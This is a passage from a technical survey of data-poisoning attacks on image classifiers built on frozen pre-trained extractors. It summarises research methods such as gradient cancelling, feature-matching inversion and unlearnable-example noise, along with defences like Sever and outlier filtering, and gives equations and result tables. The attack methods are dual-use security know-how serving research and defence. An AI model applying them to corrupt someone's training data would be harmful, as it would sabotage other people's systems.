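| MNIST, 4 or 9 | 4.3 | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8 | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9 | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Enron without points near the boundary | 0.2 | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

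The pattern fits the theory. Enron, a set of emails for training spam filters, has poorly separated classes and allows very extreme poison, and the attack raised its error by more than 30 points. Low clean error does not protect against the attack, since removing the 3% of emails nearest the boundary cut Enron's clean error to 0.2% but the attack did as much harm as before.

In the Adult row, the ratios cover only the test points that the clean classifier got right. Over all test points, separation divided by spread is 1.45, which would make the dataset look vulnerable. In the Dogfish row, which covers a small set of dog and fish pictures, the attackers could see the test set and overfitted to it. With 3% poison, the error was 31.8% on the test images but 6.5% on the clean training images. Taking both error rates into account, Suya and colleagues give an increase in error of about 8 to 9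 points.

### Restricting the permitted poison

The theory suggests that a defender can limit the damage by restricting which poison points an attacker can use. Suya and colleagues tested a filter that deletes points far from their class average. It reduced the added error from 8.7 to 4.3 percentage points on Dogfish, but only from 31.9 to 25.6 on Enron, because the Enron classes remained as poorly separated as before.

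Steinhardt, Koh and Liang had earlier calculated upper limits on the damage when a victim filters the data in this way, in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017). Assuming first that the filter knows the true class averages, they certified an error of at most 7% for telling 1s from 7s in MNIST and 10% for Dogfish, even with 30% poison. These certificates are approximate because they assume that training and test losses are close and that the filter does little harm to the clean data. On IMDB, a set of film reviews with many irrelevant features, 3% poison still raised the error from 12% to 23%.

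A real filter has to estimate the class averages from data that may already contain poison. With 30% poison, the attackers could shift those averages enough to get harmful points past the filter, and the error on the 1s and 7s rose to 40%. Estimating the averages from a small trusted set of clean examples would avoid this weakness.

### When there are many features

Features from modern extractors have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, which can help either side. Talwar (2020), in *On the Error Resistance of Hinge Loss Minimization*, gave conditions under which ordinary training resists poison without any special defence. All feature vectors have length at most 1, and a margin γ separates the classes, so that no clean point lies within γ of the best boundary. Most clean points must also have enough company. In every direction, a thin slice of space around such a point has to contain at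 least a share ρ of the data. Training then succeeds if

$$(1-\eta)\,\rho\,\gamma\,n\;>\;2\,\max_{O'\subseteq O}\Big\|\sum_{i\in O'}y_i x_i\Big\|$$

where n is the total number of examples, η the poisoned share and O the set of poisoned examples. The right-hand side measures how strongly the poison can pull in a single direction. An attacker who can choose the features freely can align them all, so the norm can be as large as ηn. With γ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, the condition then holds for poisoning fractions of up to about 0.025.

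An attacker who can only change labels is much weaker. The features of real examples point in many directions and largely cancel out, so their combined effect on the head is smaller by a factor of about √d, where d is the number of features. If the margin is at least a constant divided by √d, the head can tolerate a constant fraction of flipped labels with almost no loss of accuracy. This result also requires each class's features to be spread about equally in all directions, which may not be true of real features.

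Later work extends these guarantees to altered training methods. *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (2024) uses Talwar's condition to analyse hinge-loss training with a separate weight for each example, and *Attribute-Efficient PAC Learning of Sparse Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (2025) covers classifiers that use only a few features. Both methods tolerate a constant share of arbitrary poison.

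Hoang (2024), in *The poison of dimensionality*, shows how extra dimensions help the attacker. The victim in this analysis replaces the average gradient with a robust alternative, such as the geometric median, so that no single example can dominate. Honest examples still point in nearly unrelated directions when there are many features, while the poisoned ones can all pull the same way. With H honest and P poisoned examples, Hoang proved that poison can make any chosen head a resting point of training once the number of features D satisfies

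$$D\;\ge\;169\,\frac{H^2}{P^2}$$

The theorem assumes that honest features are equally spread in all directions, and its constants require conditions far from those of an ordinary downstream task. With 3% poison, the feature dimension D would have to be about 188,000. With the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50, the attacker would have to poison about 29% of the data, and the theorem's other conditions would require nearly 100 million honest examples. Hoang's experiments with random features on MNIST found the same trade-off at a smaller scale, in which extra features made the classifier more expressive but also gave the attacker more to exploit.

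A user cannot calculate from these results exactly how much poison a particular head can tolerate. Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, studied the narrower question of how many training labels an attacker must change to alter the prediction for one chosen test point. They proved that finding this number is NP-complete, so an efficient exact method is unlikely, and they computed upper and lower bounds instead.

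### Whether better features protect the head

If separation protects a head, a better extractor should make the head harder to poison. Suya and colleagues tested this by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with labels and saving it at several stages. They also trained LeNet, a much simpler network. They froze each network, used it to extract features from pictures of trucks and ships, and attacked a linear classifier trained on those features.

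As the extractors improved, the classes became better separated relative to both their spread and the size of the permitted poison set, and the attacks added less error. The correlation between added error and each of the two ratios was −0.98. The conclusion was similar when the pre-training data contained no trucks or ships, which is closer to how people use a downloaded extractor.

This evidence is encouraging but preliminary, because it comes from one pair of classes and a few related networks, most of them stages of the same training run. Suya and colleagues call the link only a correlation, although their theory gives a reason to expect it. The link also suggests an untested danger in combining the two attacks. Contrastive Poisoning makes the classes overlap in feature space, so a head on a poisoned extractor might be easier to poison as well as less accurate to begin with.

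The experiment's only limit on the poison was that each feature had to stay between the lowest and highest values found in clean data. A poisoned point can meet this limit and still combine feature values that no real picture would produce. An attacker who must submit pictures has fewer options, because each picture has to be one that the extractor maps to the harmful features.

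## Turning poisoned features into images

Lu and colleagues measured how much harder poisoning becomes when the attacker has to supply images instead of choosing any features. They left the extractor unpoisoned and added poisoned images only to the labelled downstream data. When the images could have any pixel values, 3% poison lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 29.5 percentage points. When the images had to look normal, the same attack lowered it by 2.5 points. An improved attack, which first finds harmful features and then searches for images that produce them, lowered it by 6.3 points.

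### What normal-looking images cost the attacker

Lu and colleagues attacked two systems. In their same-dataset probe, they used a ResNet-18 extractor that they had pre-trained on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR. It outputs 512 features, and a head trained on clean data reached 89.7% accuracy. In their transfer probe, they used a public ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet-1K with MoCo v3. It outputs 2,048 features, and the clean head reached 93.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

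After each attack, Lu and colleagues retrained the head on the clean and poisoned images together for 100 passes. In *SaTML Rebuttal*, their replies to the conference paper's reviewers, they give surveillance video as a realistic case for the same-dataset probe. An operator might pre-train an extractor on existing footage, then keep retraining the head on newly labelled clips, some of which an attacker has poisoned.

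Gradient cancelling, which searches for poison that makes training settle on a chosen bad head, did the most damage when the pixels were unrestricted, but its images were meaningless noise. As in the one-weight example, a few poisoned points can outweigh many clean ones only if their values are extreme. At a poisoning fraction of 0.03, or 1,500 images, pixel values were about 100 times larger than normal in the same-dataset probe and 290 times larger in the transfer probe. With as many poisoned images as clean ones, they were still 5 and 14 times larger than normal.

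Lu and colleagues rescale pixels before training, so that clean data lie between −2.43 and 2.75. The unrestricted attack changes these rescaled numbers directly and can produce values 100 times larger, which an ordinary image file cannot hold. The 29.5-point loss therefore applies only if the attacker can tamper with the data after loading, or if the victim accepts raw numbers without checking them.

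To keep the images plausible, Lu and colleagues clipped every value to the clean range and penalized distance from the search's clean starting image. These constraints cut the accuracy loss by 27 points, from 29.5 to 2.5. In earlier experiments that trained the whole network on poisoned data, constraints had cut the accuracy loss by only about 10 points. Freezing the extractor thus makes plausible poisoned images harder to produce with this method, even though it makes the head easier to steer.

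### From a bad head to harmful features

Lu and colleagues suspected that the combined search was too difficult, so they split it into stages. They treat the poisoned features ζ as a separate unknown and write the whole problem as

$$\min_{\nu,\,\zeta}\;\tfrac12\big\|g+G(\zeta)\big\|^2+\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\big\|f(\nu)-\zeta\big\|^2+\tfrac{\beta}{2}\big\|\mu'-\nu\big\|^2$$

Here ν stands for the poisoned images, μ′ for the clean images they start from, and f for the extractor. Both g and G(ζ) are total gradients at the target head, g for the clean data and G(ζ) for the poisoned features. The first term is small when these gradients cancel, the second when the poisoned images produce the features ζ, and the third when the poisoned images resemble the clean ones. The weights γ and β balance the three terms.

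In the first stage, the attacker corrupts the weights of the clean head to get a target. Lu and colleagues did this with a single step along the loss gradient, which produced a head with 53.0% accuracy in the same-dataset probe and 49.5% in the transfer probe. The later stages try to reproduce this head, so its accuracy sets a practical limit on the damage.

In the second stage, the attacker applies gradient cancelling to the features alone, ignoring the extractor. With 1,500 poisoned features, the retrained head scored 53.1% and 50.0%, nearly the same as the targets. The attacker has plenty of freedom because 1,500 lists of 512 features contain 768,000 adjustable numbers, while a ten-class head has only 5,130 weights and biases. The features did not have to be very extreme either. Lu and colleagues found them to be about four times larger than normal at a poisoning fraction of 0.03, and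 within the normal range at fractions of 0.2 or more.

The third stage has to turn these features into pictures. Most of the damage disappears at this point.

### Training a decoder

One approach is to train a decoder, a second network that maps the extractor's features back to images. The attacker passes clean images through the frozen extractor and trains the decoder to reconstruct each image from its features. The attacker then gives the decoder the poisoned features and takes the images it outputs.

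A plain decoder produced blurry pictures. Lu and colleagues suggest that an extractor trained by contrastive learning may not be a good encoder for reconstruction, although their plain design also gave poor pictures when they trained the encoder and decoder together. They got excellent reconstructions after adding skip connections, which pass intermediate results from the extractor's earlier layers directly to the decoder.

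But skip connections weaken the attack. They need intermediate results from a real image, so the attacker uses those of the clean starting image μ′. These contain most of the picture, and the decoder's output depended mainly on them rather than on the poisoned features. The images looked harmless, but their features remained far from the intended ones, at a squared distance of about 150. With 3% poison, this method lowered the same-dataset probe's performance by 4.2 points.

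More recent decoders might work without skip connections. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (2025) trains a decoder made of transformer blocks and upsampling layers on a frozen vision model. However, its input is a grid of features arranged by position in the image, while the poisoned features are a single vector per image with no spatial layout.

### Changing a clean image until its features match

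Feature matching does without a decoder. The attacker keeps the poisoned features fixed and adjusts the pixels of a clean image to solve

$$\min_{\nu}\;\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\big\|f(\nu)-\zeta\big\|^2+\tfrac{\beta}{2}\big\|\mu'-\nu\big\|^2$$

The method comes from a targeted attack in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018), which makes a poisoned image's features closely match those of one chosen test image. The attack leaves accuracy on other images intact. Instead of matching a test image's features, Lu and colleagues match the harmful features from their second stage.

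Each round has two steps. With J as the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels, and η as the step size, they are

$$\nu\leftarrow\nu-\eta\gamma\,J^{\top}\big(f(\nu)-\zeta\big),\qquad \nu\leftarrow\frac{\nu+\eta\beta\mu'}{1+\eta\beta}$$

The first step brings the features closer to the target, and the second moves the image back towards the original. Lu and colleagues ran 2,000 rounds with γ = 1 and a step size that started at 0.1. At the initial step size, the second step moves each pixel 2.4% of the way back to its clean value when β = 0.25, but only 0.5% when β = 0.05.

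The search stops when the two pulls balance, which happens when

$$\nu-\mu'=\frac{\gamma}{\beta}\,J^{\top}\big(\zeta-f(\nu)\big)$$

If the picture has changed at all, the left-hand side is not zero, so the penalty that keeps the picture plausible rules out an exact match between the features. Suppose an extractor has one pixel and one feature, with f(x) = 0.5x, and the pixel starts at 0. The best compromise reaches a fraction 0.25/(0.25 + β) of the desired feature, which is 50% for β = 0.25, 71% for β = 0.1 and 83% for β = 0.05. The pixel change is two-thirds larger at β = 0.05 than at β = 0.25.

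The choice of starting image also matters. Gradient cancelling begins with the features of a clean image but may move them a long way, so the original image can be a poor starting point. Lu and colleagues instead compare each poisoned feature list $z$ with the features of every clean training image $x$ and pick the image with the smallest distance $\|f(x)-z\|^2$. For 1,500 poisoned features and 50,000 images, this takes 75 million comparisons. Starting from the chosen image, the search ran faster and ended with a better match.

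Shu (2026), in *From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion*, explains that searches of this kind depend on where they start because many images can have nearly the same features. The starting point and the penalty determine which of these images the search finds. This helps an attacker who wants an inconspicuous image, as long as at least one such image produces the harmful features.

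However, the new starting image may have the wrong label. Each poisoned image takes the label of its starting image, and the head's gradient depends on that label. If the second stage designed a feature list to do harm with the label "cat", but the nearest clean image is a dog, the gradients would no longer cancel as planned. This could account for some of the lost damage.

### Results in the same-dataset probe

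The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the head on the SimCLR ResNet-18 lost under each attack, with one column per poisoning fraction. "Restricted" attacks clip pixels to the normal range and penalise changes to the picture. The row for features shows what a perfect inversion would achieve, but it is not a usable attack.

| Attack | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total gradient descent ascent, unrestricted | 4.3 | 5.5 | 13.2 | 19.3 |
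| Total gradient descent ascent, restricted | 2.2 | 2.3 | 6.0 | 11.1 |
| Gradient cancelling, unrestricted | 29.5 | 36.1 | 36.6 | 36.6 |
| Gradient cancelling, restricted | 2.5 | 2.7 | 9.4 | 14.4 |
| Gradient cancelling on features | 36.6 | 36.7 | 35.6 | 37.6 |
| Decoder inversion | 4.2 | 5.1 | 11.1 | 17.5 |
| Feature matching, β = 0.25 | 6.3 | 7.4 | 13.6 | 20.5 |
| Feature matching, β = 0.1 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.5 | 24.6 |
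| Feature matching, β = 0.05 | 14.4 | 15.4 | 17.7 | 26.5 |

(For β = 0.1 and a fraction of 0.5, Lu and colleagues print a loss of 15.47 points, but the accuracies they give imply 16.47.)

Splitting the problem helps. Feature matching with β = 0.25 did 3.8 to 6.2 points more damage than restricted gradient cancelling, and 1,500 of its images did more harm than 5,000 from the older method. Still, it did only about a sixth of the damage that its target features would have caused.

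The rows for smaller β overstate what an attacker could achieve in practice. With β = 0.1 and β = 0.05, pixel values reached about 3 and 5.5 times the normal range, so these poisons could not be saved intact as ordinary image files either. People could also easily see the noise. Only the feature-matching results for β = 0.25 come from images that an outsider could submit without obvious signs of tampering.

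Increasing the number of poisoned images from 1,500 to 5,000 had surprisingly little effect, raising the loss from 6.3 to 7.4 points. A loss of 20 points required 50,000 poisoned images, half of the combined dataset. Differences of about a point are uncertain, because the damage from poisoned features varied between 35.6 and 37.6 points, though it should hardly depend on the amount of poison. The comparison also omits 1,500 ordinary images with wrong labels, so it does not show how much the optimisation improves on simply mislabelling images. The optimised poison does have the advantage that its labels match its pictures.

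### Whether transfer is more vulnerable

Lu and colleagues conclude that transfer learning is easier to poison than the same-dataset probe. The losses for the MoCo v3 ResNet-50, again on CIFAR-10 and in percentage points, seem to support this.

| Attack | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total gradient descent ascent, unrestricted | 5.2 | 6.1 | 14.3 | 20.1 |
| Total gradient descent ascent, restricted | 3.3 | 3.6 | 7.8 | 13.1 |
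| Gradient cancelling, unrestricted | 39.4 | 40.2 | 43.0 | 43.6 |
| Gradient cancelling, restricted | 4.4 | 5.6 | 13.5 | 17.0 |
| Gradient cancelling on features | 43.0 | 43.0 | 43.0 | 43.0 |
| Decoder inversion | 5.1 | 6.1 | 13.8 | 19.0 |
| Feature matching, β = 0.25 | 21.5 | 28.0 | 35.1 | 42.3 |
| Feature matching, β = 0.1 | 33.5 | 35.3 | 42.3 | 43.4 |

The most striking difference is in feature matching with β = 0.25, which lowered downstream performance by 21.5 points at a poisoning fraction of 0.03, compared with 6.3 in the same-dataset probe. But most of that difference came from 181 of the 1,500 poisoned images, which had pixel values outside the normal range. When Lu and colleagues removed them and retrained the head, the drop shrank from 21.5 to 7.2 points. With β = 0.1, 274 images had such values, and removing them reduced the drop from 33.5 to 6.7 points.

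The remaining 7.2 points are close to the 6.3 points for the same-dataset probe, where β = 0.25 had kept the images in the normal range. The target head for transfer was 43.5 points worse than the clean head, compared with 36.7 points for the same-dataset probe, so feature matching with normal-range images achieved 17% of the target head's damage in both settings.

The restricted pixel attacks support the claim somewhat better. They did more harm in transfer at every poisoning fraction, by 1.1 to 2.0 points for total gradient descent ascent and 1.9 to 4.1 for gradient cancelling. A small difference in vulnerability may therefore be real.

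Lu and colleagues suggest that the shift from ImageNet to CIFAR-10 makes the head more vulnerable, but the cause is unclear because the two systems also differ in architecture, number of features, pre-training algorithm, amount of pre-training data and image size. Pre-training the same network in the same way on both datasets, then attacking the same CIFAR-10 head, would isolate the effect of the shift.

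### Other extractors and other tasks

Lu and colleagues repeated the transfer attack with two other extractors and two other datasets. The vision transformer in the table is a ViT-Base pre-trained on ImageNet with MoCo v3, and the CLIP model is the image encoder from OpenAI's ResNet-50 CLIP. PatchCamelyon contains small images of lymph-node tissue, and the head must detect whether a tumour has spread there. All losses are in percentage points at a poisoning fraction of 0.03, and the figures for feature matching exclude abnormal images.

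| Extractor | Downstream task | Clean accuracy (%) | Unrestricted gradient cancelling | Restricted gradient cancelling | Feature matching, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3 ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10 | 93.0 | 39.4 | 4.4 | 7.2 |
| MoCo v3 ViT-Base | CIFAR-10 | 98.9 | 40.1 | 4.3 | 6.3 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10 | 92.3 | 41.2 | 4.4 | 7.1 |
| MoCo v3 ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100 | 79.9 | 36.8 | 3.3 | 6.7 |
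| MoCo v3 ResNet-50 | PatchCamelyon | 79.1 | 49.1 | 11.0 | 15.3 |

On CIFAR-10 the results were very similar for all three extractors, although CLIP learned from captions and the transformer processes images quite differently from a ResNet. A better extractor did not give much protection. The transformer made only about a sixth as many errors as the ResNet-50 on clean data, yet poisoning lowered its accuracy by almost as many points as the ResNet-50's.

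Lu and colleagues also tested the transformer at higher poisoning fractions. At fractions of 0.1, 0.5 and 1, feature matching lowered transfer performance by 7.9, 15.0 and 19.3 points, compared with 7.4, 13.6 and 20.5 points for the same-dataset probe. This is further evidence that transfer is not much more vulnerable to this attack when the images stay in the normal range.

PatchCamelyon is the exception. The head trained on 5,000 images, and 150 poisoned ones lowered its accuracy from 79.1% to 63.8%. Guessing gives 50% on this two-class task, so the attack removed more than half of the accuracy above chance, compared with about 9% on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with the same extractor.

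Tissue scans look very different from the photographs in ImageNet, and Lu and colleagues suggest that such a large shift makes a head more fragile. PatchCamelyon also had only two classes and a tenth as many training images as the CIFAR datasets, which could explain the fragility instead. Or the extractor may separate healthy and diseased tissue poorly, which would fit Suya and colleagues' finding that linear classifiers are easier to poison when their classes overlap. Whatever the cause, the loss of 6 or 7 points on everyday photographs may not be typical of medical images.

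### Removing outliers with Sever

A victim can discard the abnormal images in the transfer probe with a simple check of pixel values. Poison that passes this check may still pull on the head in an unusual way. The defence in *Sever* (2018) looks for examples with large gradients that point in a common direction. The victim trains the head, computes each example's gradient $\nabla\ell_i$, subtracts the average gradient $\bar g$, and finds the direction v in which the results are most spread out. Each example then gets the score

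$$\tau_i=\big((\nabla\ell_i-\bar g)^{\top}v\big)^2$$

and the victim removes the examples with the highest scores and trains again.

In their replies to reviewers, Lu and colleagues report how this changed the damage in the same-dataset probe at a poisoning fraction of 0.03.

| Attack | Loss before Sever (points) | Loss after Sever (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient cancelling, unrestricted | 29.5 | 1.1 |
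| Gradient cancelling, restricted | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Feature matching, β = 0.05 | 14.4 | 3.4 |
| Feature matching, β = 0.25 | 6.3 | 5.6 |

The Sever defense reversed the ranking of the attacks. The unrestricted poison, which had done the most damage, became nearly harmless. Feature matching with β = 0.25 lost only a tenth of its effect and became the strongest attack. It probably evades detection because its images have to stay close to real ones, so their gradients are less unusual.

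The test favoured the victim in two ways. Sever removed the same share of the data as the attacker had added, although a real victim would have to guess that share, and none of the attacks anticipated the defence. An attacker who did anticipate it could add a penalty for high scores to the second stage.

### When the victim uses another extractor

The attacker makes the poison for a particular extractor, but the victim may switch to a different one. To test whether the poison would still work, Lu and colleagues took the unrestricted poison that had lowered the ResNet-18 system's accuracy by 29.5 points and used it to train a head on a pre-trained ResNet-50, again for CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell by only 6.2 points. They see this as a further sign that the poisoned images exploit details of one network and contain no real content.

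An attacker who does not know the extractor would therefore do much less harm. A victim who suspects poisoning could run the same labelled data through several extractors, train a head on each set of features, and check whether one performs unusually badly. This evidence comes from one pair of networks and from poison that could not be stored as an image file. Feature matching starts from real pictures and keeps them recognisable, so its poison might transfer differently.

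### Why harmful features are hard to invert

Much of the head's protection depends on inversion remaining difficult, because an exact inversion would raise the loss in the same-dataset probe from 6.3 to 36.6 points. Lu and colleagues find the difficulty surprising. Research on adversarial examples has shown that tiny changes to an image can move its features a long way. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026), for instance, aims to make imperceptible changes to test images that steer any classifier built on a public encoder towards a chosen prediction.

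The two findings are compatible. A small change to an image may move its features far in some directions without reaching a particular point, and some points may not match the features of any image. In a standard ResNet, each final feature is an average of numbers that cannot be negative. The second stage of the attack doesn't enforce this, so its target features can include negative values that no image can produce.

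An experiment by Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, suggests another reason. They took the features of 64 ImageNet images, added random noise and searched for images that matched the noisy features. They measured the changes by correlation distance, which is 0 for a perfect correlation and 1 for none. In the lower and middle layers of VGG19, noise could move the features by 0.7 while the recovered image stayed within 0.1 of the original. Lower layers of DINOv2 and CLIP behaved similarly. If poisoned features behave the same way, a search for a matching image would mostly return the clean image, which is harmless. However, the effect was strongest in layers well before the final one, and an attacker's changes are not random.

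Newer inversion methods mostly serve purposes other than poisoning. Shu's method interprets a network by tracing a feature back through the computation that produced it. This requires the original image, which a poisoned feature doesn't have. *What Your Features Reveal* (2025) reconstructs private images from intercepted features, using a generative model to move each result towards the distribution of natural images. An attacker could use such a model to make poisoned images look realistic, but this might also remove whatever made the features harmful.

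The attacker could also run the search for more rounds. The algorithm of Lu and colleagues allows repeated rounds, in which the attacker adjusts the harmful features towards ones that the current images can produce, then adjusts the images again. Their experiments used only one round. With more, the attacker might find features that are slightly less harmful but much easier to produce with images.

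Direct inversion has worked better under conditions more favorable to the attacker. In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) start with a gradient that would wreck training and search for images that produce it. They tested the attack on a small convolutional network learning CIFAR-10 from scratch. When poisoned images with valid pixel values made up 1% of each batch, training broke down in three of four runs.

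Bouaziz and colleagues' attacker, however, sees the network's current weights and makes new poison at every training step, while the attacker of Lu and colleagues has to prepare one fixed set in advance. The victim's optimiser also mattered. With Adam, which rescales the gradients, the poison slowed training but did not make it collapse. They found the same trade-off between damage and plausibility as in feature matching. The attack weakened when they required valid pixel values, and weakened again when every poisoned image had to lie close to a real one.

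## Perturbing the whole downstream dataset

Injected poison competes with the clean examples around it. Another kind of downstream attacker, such as the dataset's publisher, slightly alters every labelled image, leaving no clean data. On CIFAR-10, the best-known noise of this kind lowers accuracy by about 75 points for a network trained from scratch, but by less than 8 for a linear head on an unpoisoned, frozen extractor. Two methods from 2026 do far more damage to pre-trained networks, but in every reported test the victim retrained at least part of the extractor.

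### Noise that predicts the label

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, introduced error-minimising noise, the original method for making unlearnable examples. As in Contrastive Poisoning, the attacker looks for network weights θ and noise δ that together minimise the training loss, which here is the classification loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

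The attacker alternates between the two in the same way and stops when the network makes almost no errors on the noisy images. The network must train only a little between rounds, so that most of the drop in loss comes from the noise.

Error-minimising noise reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 to 16.4% when all images in a class shared the same noise, and to 19.9% when each image had its own. Random per-image noise of the same size did little harm. Random per-class noise did more, but a victim could avoid most of the damage by stopping training after about 15 passes through the data. Error-minimising noise kept accuracy below 23% throughout training.

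The effect depends on altering every image. When Huang and colleagues added per-image noise to 80% of the images, accuracy was 86.9%, compared with 84.3% for training on the clean 20% alone. Adversarial training can also weaken the effect. Fu, He and colleagues (2022) found in *Robust Unlearnable Examples* that its worst-case changes to the images can raise the loss on noisy images again, so the network resumes learning. Their own noise minimises the loss after the worst-case change.

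An experiment with faces suggested early on that extractors would be harder to attack than classifiers. Huang and colleagues added noise to the training photographs of 50 people in a dataset of 10,575. The trained network recognised these people in only 16% of clean test photographs, compared with 86% for everyone else. But its features still worked well for judging whether two photographs showed the same person, though less well for the 50 than for the others. The network had learned to describe faces from the remaining 10,525 people. Only noise on everyone's photographs ruined the features. The chance that the network ranked a matching pair above a non-matching one then fell from 0.998 to 0.532, where guessing gives 0.5.

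### A pattern that a linear classifier can read

In *Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks Are Shortcuts* (2021), later published as *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues took the noise from four attacks on CIFAR-10, gave each pattern the label of its image, and fitted a linear classifier to the noise alone. It reached 100% training accuracy on three of the four, including error-minimising noise, and 91.5% on the fourth, adversarial poisoning. The same kind of classifier reached only 49.9% on the clean images. The noise is almost linearly separable, so flat boundaries in pixel space can sort nearly all of it by class.

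To test whether this property is enough for an attack, Yu and colleagues made separable noise without any network or images. They assigned each class a corner of a hypercube and drew random points around it. They used each coordinate of a point to fill a patch of eight by eight pixels, then scaled the result down until it was hard to see. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 with this noise scored 13.5%. Making the noise took under three seconds on an ordinary processor, while error-minimising noise took about an hour on a graphics processor. Without the patches, random cropping and flipping were enough to defeat the noise.

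Separability makes an attack possible but does not determine its strength, as the near-zero correlation reported in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* shows. It does help explain why the victim's choice of training matters so much. A new network can shape its first layers around the pattern. A frozen extractor f can't, and for small noise its output is approximately

$$f(x+\delta)\approx f(x)+J(x)\,\delta$$

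where J(x) holds the derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels. The head receives only the second term as a possible shortcut. If J(x) shrinks the noise, or turns the same pattern into different feature changes for different images, noise that was easy to separate in pixel space may be hard to separate in feature space.

In 2021, Yu and colleagues proposed training only a linear layer on features from a pre-trained network, and reported that this defended against existing attacks. They expected the defense to work when the pre-training data resemble the data for the new task.

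### The same noise with three kinds of training

Lu and colleagues measured the difference on CIFAR-10 three years later. For the frozen case, they optimised the noise with the extractor fixed, so the attacker knew exactly which network the victim would use. They used the same two extractors as in their injected-poison attacks, the ResNet-18 for the same-dataset probe and the ResNet-50 for transfer. Accuracies are percentages, and the last column gives the share of above-chance accuracy that remained.

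| Network | What the victim trains | Clean data | Noisy data | Loss (points) | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Everything, from scratch | 94.77 | 19.93 | 74.84 | 12% |
| ResNet-18, pre-trained | Everything | 95.22 | 68.79 | 26.43 | 69% |
| ResNet-18, pre-trained | Linear head only | 89.71 | 82.16 | 7.55 | 91% |
| ResNet-50 | Everything, from scratch | 94.42 | 18.89 | 75.53 | 11% |
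| ResNet-50, pre-trained | Everything | 95.09 | 66.05 | 29.04 | 66% |
| ResNet-50, pre-trained | Linear head only | 93.03 | 85.15 | 7.88 | 91% |

Lu and colleagues copied the two from-scratch rows from separate experiments by Huang and colleagues. The ResNet-50 from-scratch row also involves no transfer, since that network was never trained on ImageNet.

The differences in starting accuracy don't explain the result. On clean data, freezing the ResNet-18 lowers accuracy by 5.5 points compared with updating all its weights. On noisy data, freezing it raises accuracy by 13.4 points, and freezing the ResNet-50 raises it by 19.1. The noise still harms a frozen system, raising the error rate from 10.3% to 17.8% in the same-dataset probe and from 7.0% to 14.9% in transfer. However, altering all 50,000 images did little more damage than adding 1,500 images made by feature matching, which lowered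 accuracy by 6.3 and 7.2 points.

The objective suggests one reason why downstream performance drops only slightly. To lower the head's training loss, the noise has to move each image's features further onto the correct side of the boundary, so the head trains on examples that are too easy. It then misclassifies more of the clean test images near the boundary, because they don't have the added noise, but the direction it has learned should still be roughly right.

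An attacker could instead push features onto the wrong side of the decision boundary while keeping the labels, as adversarial poisoning does. Lu and colleagues did not try this against a frozen extractor. Their 7.55-point result is for one type of noise, and other noise within the same bound may do more harm.

### What pre-trained layers do to the noise

Two papers from 2026 examine why pre-training protects the learner. Li, Xu and colleagues, in *When Priors Backfire*, fine-tuned all the weights of an ImageNet pre-trained ResNet-18 on noisy CIFAR-10. As they replaced more of its pre-trained layers with random ones, accuracy on clean test images fell steadily. They also found that the weights of a network trained from scratch on error-minimising noise hardly moved, because the shortcut reduced the loss almost at once. The pre-trained network's weights moved about as far as they did on clean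 data, and its training and test accuracy rose together.

Their explanation is that a pre-trained network already has features that respond to the real content of images. Connecting these features to the labels is easy, so learning the noise is no longer a much faster way to lower the loss.

Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), a different group from Wang, Zhu and Gao, tested which layers give the protection in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*. They froze some of a ResNet-18's four main blocks at their pre-trained weights and trained the rest on noisy CIFAR-10. The table shows percentage accuracy on clean test images.

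| Noise | Trained from scratch | Deep blocks 3 and 4 frozen | Shallow blocks 1 and 2 frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.40 | 93.42 | 90.54 |
| Error-minimising | 18.47 | 43.15 | 64.93 |
| Robust error-minimising | 17.25 | 24.83 | 45.76 |
| NTGA | 11.83 | 14.57 | 67.12 |
| Autoregressive | 13.91 | 12.41 | 79.27 |
| SHR | 12.06 | 13.96 | 43.19 |

NTGA generates its noise using a mathematical approximation of how wide networks train. In autoregressive noise, which *Beyond Full Poisoning* describes as another shortcut, each pixel's noise is computed from neighbouring pixels. SHR combines synthetic noise with an objective that makes the noise harder to remove.

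Freezing the two shallow blocks preserved 21 to 67 points more accuracy than freezing the two deep ones. The number of trainable weights can't explain this. The deep blocks contain most of the network's weights, so a victim who freezes only the shallow blocks has more freedom to fit the noise, yet learns more of the real content. The table has no column for a fully frozen network, or for a pre-trained one with every layer trainable.

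Wang and colleagues then followed the noise through the network. With Φ as the output of the layers up to some depth, they measured the relative change that the noise causes:

$$\mathrm{PTR}=\frac{\|\Phi(x+\delta)-\Phi(x)\|_2}{\|\Phi(x)\|_2}$$

In a network trained from scratch on noisy data, this ratio grew from layer to layer, so the network had learned to amplify the noise. The ratio stayed small when the shallow layers were frozen, and the features of a clean image and its noisy copy had a cosine similarity above 0.98 in the first two blocks.

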